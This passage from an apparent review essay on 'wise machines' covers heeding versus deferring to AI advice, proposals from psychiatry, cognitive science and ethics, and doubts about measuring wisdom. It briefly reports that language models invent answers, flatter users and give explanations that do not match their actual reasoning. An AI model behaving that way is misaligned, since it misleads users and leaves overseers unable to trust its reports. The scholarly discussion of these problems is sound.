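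To isolate the worry, they imagine a perfect superintelligence, which surpasses humans in every cognitive respect and shares our values. The principle behind the worry, which they call epistemic fulfilment, is that we should exercise our reason as much as possible, because exercising reason is necessary for human flourishing and we should pursue and prioritise whatever is necessary for flourishing.

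The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. Sleep is also necessary for flourishing, but nobody should sleep as much as possible. A more modest principle would be that we should exercise reason enough to keep it in good order and use it on the questions that matter most.

### Deferring and heeding

Critics of Eisikovits and Feldman can ask why anyone should protect human judgement if it harms people. A defendant who gets an unfair sentence has little reason to care that sentencing gave the judge good practice. Tsai and Ku trace this criticism to a principle of epistemic deference, which they take from Bostrom. On this principle, we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely than ours to be true on most topics. We already defer to doctors and scientists without obviously losing our wisdom.

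Eisikovits and Feldman answered that people value both good outcomes and their own ability to judge, and that losing practice in some areas may weaken judgement in all of them. Tsai and Ku think these replies restate epistemic fulfilment. This is a little unfair to the second reply, because weaker judgement would also lead to worse outcomes whenever the AI was unavailable or wrong. That concern would not apply if the AI were perfect and always available.

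Tsai and Ku see the conflict as one between Aristotelian and utilitarian ethics that could go on indefinitely. Rather than try to settle it, they propose a third principle, epistemic heed, that should satisfy both sides. They argue that we fulfil our nature by reasoning for ourselves, so we should do so as much as possible. But we may make mistakes, and a perfect superintelligence can guarantee us against them, so we should also heed its opinion whenever possible.

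The difference between heeding and deferring is clearest in an example. Suppose a farmer must decide whether to sell the family farm, and the AI advises her to sell. If she defers, its advice replaces all her other reasons. Had it told her to keep the farm, she would have kept it. If she heeds the advice, she goes through several steps:

- She thinks the question through herself. The farm is in debt and her knees are bad, but she believes that her son will want to take over.
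- She makes sure that she understands the AI's advice, its reasoning and the data behind it. The AI has read ten years of her son's messages and concludes that he will not come back.
- She compares the two judgements and finds that they differ about her son.
- She gives serious weight to the AI's advantages, which include more data, better estimates of probability and freedom from human biases.
- She decides with both judgements in view, and tries to learn from the difference.

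Tsai and Ku offer this as a suggestion. They regard heeding as a skill, so no fixed procedure could capture it.

They accept deference in some cases. They follow the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who holds that knowledge we get by trusting someone is still knowledge. For many financial, legal and medical questions, information is all we need. The farmer can accept the AI's figure for the tax on the sale. Sosa thinks deeper choices require us to understand the reasons ourselves, and the decision to sell is probably one of them.

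A defender of deference may object that heeding a correct answer does not make it any more correct, so the extra thinking is wasted. Tsai and Ku reply that defenders of deference want correct judgements, not saved effort, and would accept a great deal of mental work to get them. People also walk or run for exercise when driving would be faster.

The comparison with exercise is apt, but it helps only if reasoning is good for us in the way running is. A utilitarian who doubts this can still say that we should take the easier of two routes to the same answer. The last step also has a problem. If the farmer always ends up agreeing with a perfect AI, her own reasoning never changes the decision she would have reached by deferring. If she sometimes overrules it, she will be wrong, since the AI is perfect, and so she does not get the full benefit of both principles.

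Tsai's own theory of well-being makes the choice harder. If well-being is attitude success, and the AI is better at getting people what they want, deference might improve their lives. Tsai could answer that a success counts only when it is the person's own. In a 2024 paper, he and Ku used the concept of achievement to address the related question of when elite athletes should be allowed to use technology.

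### When the AI is wrong

Real AI systems make mistakes, and users often cannot tell when. Tsai and Ku say that their worry applies to current AI too, but they expect people to notice the faults of immature systems and so think for themselves. There is reason to doubt this, because research they cite themselves, including an experimental study by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), shows that people tend to trust AI even when its advice is wrong.

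If the AI has misread the son's messages and the farmer was right about him, asking for its reasoning would help her find a mistake in the reasoning, but not one in data she cannot check. Tsai and Ku suggest that a disagreement is a sign that the human may have erred and a chance to learn from it. In this case, she would learn to distrust her own sound judgement. If she and the AI made the same mistake, they would not disagree, and she would have no sign that anything was wrong.

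Some invented figures show what heeding can achieve. Suppose the AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the user 70%, with independent errors. They disagree on 34% of the questions, and the AI is right in about four out of five of those cases. A user who cannot tell when the AI is wrong does best to defer to it every time, which gets her 90% right. If she instead keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 80% right. But if she can spot half of the cases in which she is right and the AI is wrong, and follows the AI in all the others, she gets 93.5% right.

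So with a fallible AI, heeding it produces better decisions than deferring to it only if the user's judgement is good enough to catch some of its errors. Eisikovits and Feldman expect people to lose this ability through lack of practice. A utilitarian therefore also has a reason to keep practising, whether or not Aristotle was right about human flourishing.

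## Other researchers on wise machines, 2020–2026

Spence (2023), in *Smart Machines and Wise Guys*, discusses Tsai's 2020 paper and calls it innovative. The other main proposals for wise machines do not cite it. They come from psychiatry, cognitive science and machine ethics, and where they agree with Tsai, they seem to do so independently.

Some of these researchers were in contact with one another. Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines* with Wallach, began working on wisdom with Brett Karlan at the University of Pittsburgh. The two thank the psychologist Igor Grossmann for his comments at their workshops. Grossmann later co-wrote an article on wise machines that cites theirs.

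### Artificial wisdom from psychiatry

Jeste, Graham and colleagues (2020), who work mainly on ageing and mental health in San Diego, model artificial wisdom on human wisdom as psychologists and neuroscientists describe it in *Beyond artificial intelligence*. They treat human wisdom as a personality trait that includes control of one's emotions, compassion, self-reflection, the ability to give good advice, and a balance between being decisive and accepting uncertainty. They argue that technology should aim at wisdom because wisdom is associated with happiness, health and less loneliness, while intelligence alone guarantees none of these.

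People with damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex, or with one form of dementia, may lose their wisdom without any fall in IQ. This is some evidence that intelligence is not enough for wisdom in people, but it is less clear how an engineer should use it. Jeste and colleagues say that artificial wisdom will be based on the neurobiology of human wisdom, yet the three principles they propose concern only behaviour. A wise system would learn from experience and from several points of view, treat people with compassion, and recognise its users' emotions and help them manage those emotions. It might, for example, act as a "wisdom coach" that helps someone see a distressing event differently.

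Jeste and colleagues hold that only humans can truly be wise, because wisdom requires consciousness, autonomy, a will and an understanding of other minds. They present this as generally agreed and do not argue for it. On their view, a computer could still perform wise acts, which is a weaker claim than the one Tsai wanted to establish.

They also propose a test based on Alan Turing's. An evaluator asks a person and a machine questions by text, perhaps about moral dilemmas, without knowing which is which. The machine passes if the evaluator cannot reliably tell them apart. But this tests whether a machine sounds human rather than whether it is wise. If the person gives foolish advice, a machine could pass by being equally foolish, while one that gave much better advice might fail.

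### People and algorithms deciding together

*Engineered wisdom for learning machines* (Karlan and Allen, 2022) begins with a fatal accident. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. The software tried several times to classify her but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The employee meant to take over in an emergency had mostly been looking at her phone, because the car had been driving well.

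Karlan and Allen therefore look for wisdom in the people and the algorithm working together. They take practical wisdom to be the knowledge, understanding and skill that help someone make better decisions in some domain. They emphasise breadth and metacognitive awareness, which means knowing one's own limits and those of the situation, and choosing a strategy to suit. For example, a wise loan officer knows that the bank's algorithm may discriminate against minorities, and so rechecks its rejections of minority applicants. Forbidding the algorithm to consider race would not be enough, because it can often infer race from the other data.

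The officer's second look resembles what Tsai and Ku later called heeding. It also depends on the officer staying alert, which is hard when the algorithm is usually right. Karlan and Allen recognise this problem in the Uber case, where hours of successful driving could make any supervisor bored and complacent. They conclude that designers, as well as users, need wisdom. Microsoft's designers lacked it in 2016, when they released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Tay soon produced racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Karlan and Allen think companies that advertise their AI as "safe" make complacency worse, because customers may stop checking what the AI does.

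Karlan and Allen's concept of wisdom is narrower than Tsai's. It allows a tennis player to be wiser about her forehand than her backhand, and a bank could train its staff to be wise in this sense without anyone knowing what a good life is. Karlan and Allen take no position on how far wisdom has to be moral.

### Whether wisdom can be put into rules

Spence also asks whether people and machines could share wisdom while people stay in full control. They would share it in the way that the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks moral agency is distributed between people and technology. For example, an ultrasound scan affects what expectant parents decide because it tells them about the health of the foetus.

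The difficulty he raises for Tsai comes from virtue ethics, through a 2019 chapter by Swartwood and Valerie Tiberius. Virtue ethicists argue that wise understanding is uncodifiable, meaning that no set of principles captures it. One proposed principle is that the right action is the one likely to produce the most happiness in the long run. If this principle covered everything that mattered in every situation, people with no virtue could get reliable guidance from it. Virtue ethicists think every such principle leaves something out, so people have to acquire wisdom through experience and reflection.

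This is a serious objection to top-down designs, but it does not obviously apply to systems that learn. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) starts from the same idea and concludes that engineers cannot preprogram practical wisdom, so a machine would have to acquire it through machine learning. *Artificial consciousness*, an article on ethical AI, likewise describes a wise agent as one that learns new contexts, improvises on existing patterns, and revises its behaviour after seeing how people respond.

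Virtue ethicists who say wisdom cannot be codified deny only that there are principles a person could pick up and apply. A trained network could therefore be wise without refuting them, even though it is a program. The language model GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters. Programmers usually cannot tell what a network of that size has learned, and nobody could use its parameters as guidance for living.

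The experience requirement is harder to meet. A language model learns largely from text, and reading about a divorce is different from going through one. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* describes practical wisdom as judgement that people form through experience, reflection and dealings with others, and denies that AI systems have it or can develop a character. If virtue ethicists mean the experience of living a life, a model will not get it from more training data.

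Anthropic aims for its Claude models to have practical wisdom. In its constitution for Claude, which the Prindle Institute quotes, the company generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, though it keeps a few fixed prohibitions.

### Compassion as the aim

*Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being* (Graves and Compson, 2024) draws on Buddhism and psychological research to describe an AI that responds to suffering. Graves and Compson have in mind work such as dementia and palliative care, which makes heavy demands on the compassion of human carers. Mark Graves also discusses the approach in *Teaching AI to Care*, an AI and Faith podcast episode about whether making AI wiser, not just smarter, is the key to making it safe.

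Compassion gives a machine the goal of relieving suffering, but that is as vague as the goal of health. A compassionate machine would still have to work out which suffering a patient most wants to avoid.

### Wisdom as metacognition

*Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Karimi and nine colleagues, gives the most detailed plan for building a wise machine. The group, which includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, posted a preprint in 2024 and published the article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026.

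They think people need wisdom for intractable problems, which nobody can solve by calculation. Two values may conflict with no common scale for comparing them, or a situation may be unlike anything the person has met before. People handle such problems with object-level strategies, which produce possible answers. These include rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst-case scenario", stories about how events might unfold, and formal tools such as risk scores. These strategies often give conflicting advice, as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do.

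People therefore also need metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones. Metacognition is monitoring and steering one's own thinking. Here it means finding the information that a strategy needs, choosing between strategies that conflict, and checking that the result makes sense. Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a puzzling patient:

- She realises that she does not understand the symptoms, which is intellectual humility.
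- She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better.
- She considers whether anything unusual about this patient makes the colleague's knowledge less relevant.
- She adopts the colleague's view.

Johnson and colleagues call the last step epistemic deference and count it as part of wisdom. Tsai and Ku might call it heeding, because Daphne has thought about the case herself and considered whether the advice applies.

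On this account, metacognition is the weak point of current AI. Language models can sort mathematical problems by the method that solves them, and on easier problems they can tell whether a step was correct. But they often invent an answer when they should say they don't know, and they misjudge how strong their evidence is. Most of the studies behind these criticisms date from 2024 and 2025, so they did not test the newest models. But *Architectural Wisdom*, from June 2026, reports that models still invent answers and flatter users, even though they have become far more capable.

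Johnson and colleagues expect better metacognition to make AI more robust, explainable, cooperative and safe. A system that detected an unfamiliar situation could lower its confidence, and one that found gaps in its training data could request more. It would cooperate better if it could judge whom to believe and what its partners could do, since it may otherwise overestimate people. A surgical robot that could anticipate its own failures would be safer. These predictions rest on an analogy with people rather than on experiments.

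The prediction about explanations is the least certain. If people observe their own reasoning, a machine might learn to do the same and report what it finds. But some psychologists think people mostly guess at plausible reasons afterwards. Language models seem to do something similar, since researchers have found that their explanations do not always match the reasoning behind their answers. A machine's explanations might therefore be useful even if they are not true.

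Johnson and colleagues also propose giving superintelligent AI good ways of reasoning instead of a fixed set of values, because people disagree about values and today's values may be mistaken. A system might, for example, lean towards doing nothing when an action would be harmful by any one of several conflicting moral standards. Somebody would still have to make a value judgment about which standards count.

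Training a model to be wise is difficult because the usual methods reward its outputs, and it can copy what a wise person would say without reasoning wisely. Johnson and colleagues suggest that trainers could have the model state its strategy along with its answer, and reward it only if both are right. If a user asks whether a lump on her neck is cancer, for example, the right strategy might be to admit that the model cannot tell without an examination. Alternatively, trainers could first teach the model to recognise when humility is called for, and then teach it to act humbly. With either method, the model might learn to name the right strategy without using it.

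Training may also not be enough if the model's design limits what it can learn. Designers might then have to change the model itself, perhaps by adding a checkpoint that makes it stop and seek outside verification when its confidence is too low.

### What a wisdom score would measure

Johnson and colleagues propose adapting tests that psychologists use on people to find out whether a machine has become wiser. The model would read a detailed dilemma and reflect on what should happen next, and raters would score its reflections on criteria fixed in advance. The dilemmas would have to be new, because published ones appear in training data. Some should concern the model's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

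Swartwood (2020), in *Can we measure practical wisdom?*, gives reasons to doubt that such scores measure wisdom. Researchers can measure expertise in chess because they can tell who wins. That is how they know that choosing the best move is a good test of chess skill and remembering positions is a poor one. Swartwood imagines a game called Mess, played with the same board and pieces. The player with the more coherent and beautiful strategy wins, but nobody agrees on what that means. We could not test for expertise at Mess, because we could not check whether people who did well on the test were any better at the game.

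His example of teaching is closer to the proposed tests of AI. In a large American study, trained raters watched videos of lessons and scored teachers on good practices, such as engaging students and giving useful feedback. The scores did not correlate significantly with how much the students learned. A critical remark may help one student but badly discourage another. Similarly, a model might score well for humility and considering many perspectives but still give bad advice, as may have happened with the high-scoring answer about the 15-year-old's marriage.

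Karlan and Allen reply to Swartwood with what they call a component-first view, on which wisdom is nothing more than the components that psychologists measure. Nobody then has to define success in living before measuring a component such as humility. This defends the measurements but makes them less interesting, because most people want to know whether a machine's advice would improve their lives, and they could not learn that from a high score for its components.

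Some tests of metacognition do meet Swartwood's condition. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be right, and anyone with an answer key can check. Researchers studying metacognition in AI have concentrated on these tests, which are easier to run but far removed from everyday dilemmas. Tsai's theory of well-being could also supply a success condition for advice about life. Researchers could spend several years following people who received the advice, to see how far they achieved what mattered to them overall. This would be slow, and a hedonist would not accept it as a measure of well-being.

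### Objections to building wise machines

A machine that passed a good test might still have bad aims. *Architectural Wisdom* argues that wisdom "must be installed, not deduced", because an agent can look far ahead, consider everyone affected and avoid irreversible losses without asking whether its goal is worth pursuing. This is its reply to the view that a truly intelligent agent would do these things because they affect its chances of achieving any goal. Metacognition does not ensure good aims either, since a confidence trickster is more dangerous if he knows the limits of his knowledge and sees things from his victim's point of view.

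Johnson and colleagues point out that people who reason wisely tend to cooperate more and care more about the common good. They suggest that this may be because concern for others benefits people who deal with each other repeatedly or have a reputation to protect. If so, there is little reason to expect the same concern from a superintelligence, which might not need anyone's cooperation. They also expect AI to remain a tool rather than act autonomously, at least in the medium term. This is hard to reconcile with their own remark that AI systems increasingly act as agents.

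Their best reply is that companies are making AI more capable anyway, and that trying to give it humility and balance is better than not trying. This is convincing for a system whose aims are roughly decent, but better metacognition might only help a system with bad aims pursue them with fewer mistakes.

Another worry is that people could not check a wise machine's judgement. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, an entry in an essay competition on automating wisdom, treats wisdom as the ability to form good views by intuition. It compares wisdom to a network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network suggests promising moves at a glance, and a systematic search then examines what might follow. The network cannot explain its suggestions, and people would likewise have to take a wise AI's insights on faith. The essay favours a "Peter Singer AI", named after the philosopher,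 which works out the implications of shared moral intuitions in steps that people can check. It recommends waiting to build a wise "Dalai Lama AI" until people have good grounds to trust one.

Tsai could reply that a machine unable to explain its successes would not be wise, because his fourth condition requires it to know why it succeeded. But a machine with that knowledge would be hard to tell from one that merely produced plausible explanations. The essay's preferred machine has the same problem, since the steps it writes out might not be the ones that led to its answer. The essay therefore calls for training AI to report its thinking truthfully. If engineers could do that, a wise machine would also be easier to trust.

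Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, criticize many writers on AI for picturing human intelligence as a Swiss Army knife, a collection of tools that each do one job. Everyday life, unlike chess, has no precise goal or limited set of moves. Hasselberger and Lott distinguish completing tasks efficiently from engaging intelligently in an activity, and connect ordinary common sense with practical wisdom.

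A visit to a friend whose father has just died can illustrate the distinction. Someone who treated the visit as a task might set out to cheer her up, and succeed by telling funny stories. Someone engaged in the visit would notice that she wanted to talk about the funeral, and later that she wanted to stop. What counts as a good visit becomes clear only as it goes on.

Hasselberger and Lott ask what a machine would have to be able to do, and leave open whether any machine could do it. They do not require it to work as a brain does. Specification would take it part of the way, because a machine that worked out what health meant for a dying patient, and reconsidered when she grew weaker, would be doing more than completing a task somebody else had defined. A critic could still say that engagement requires having something at stake, and that a machine that only gives advice has nothing to lose,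 whereas the visitor may lose a friend if the afternoon goes badly.
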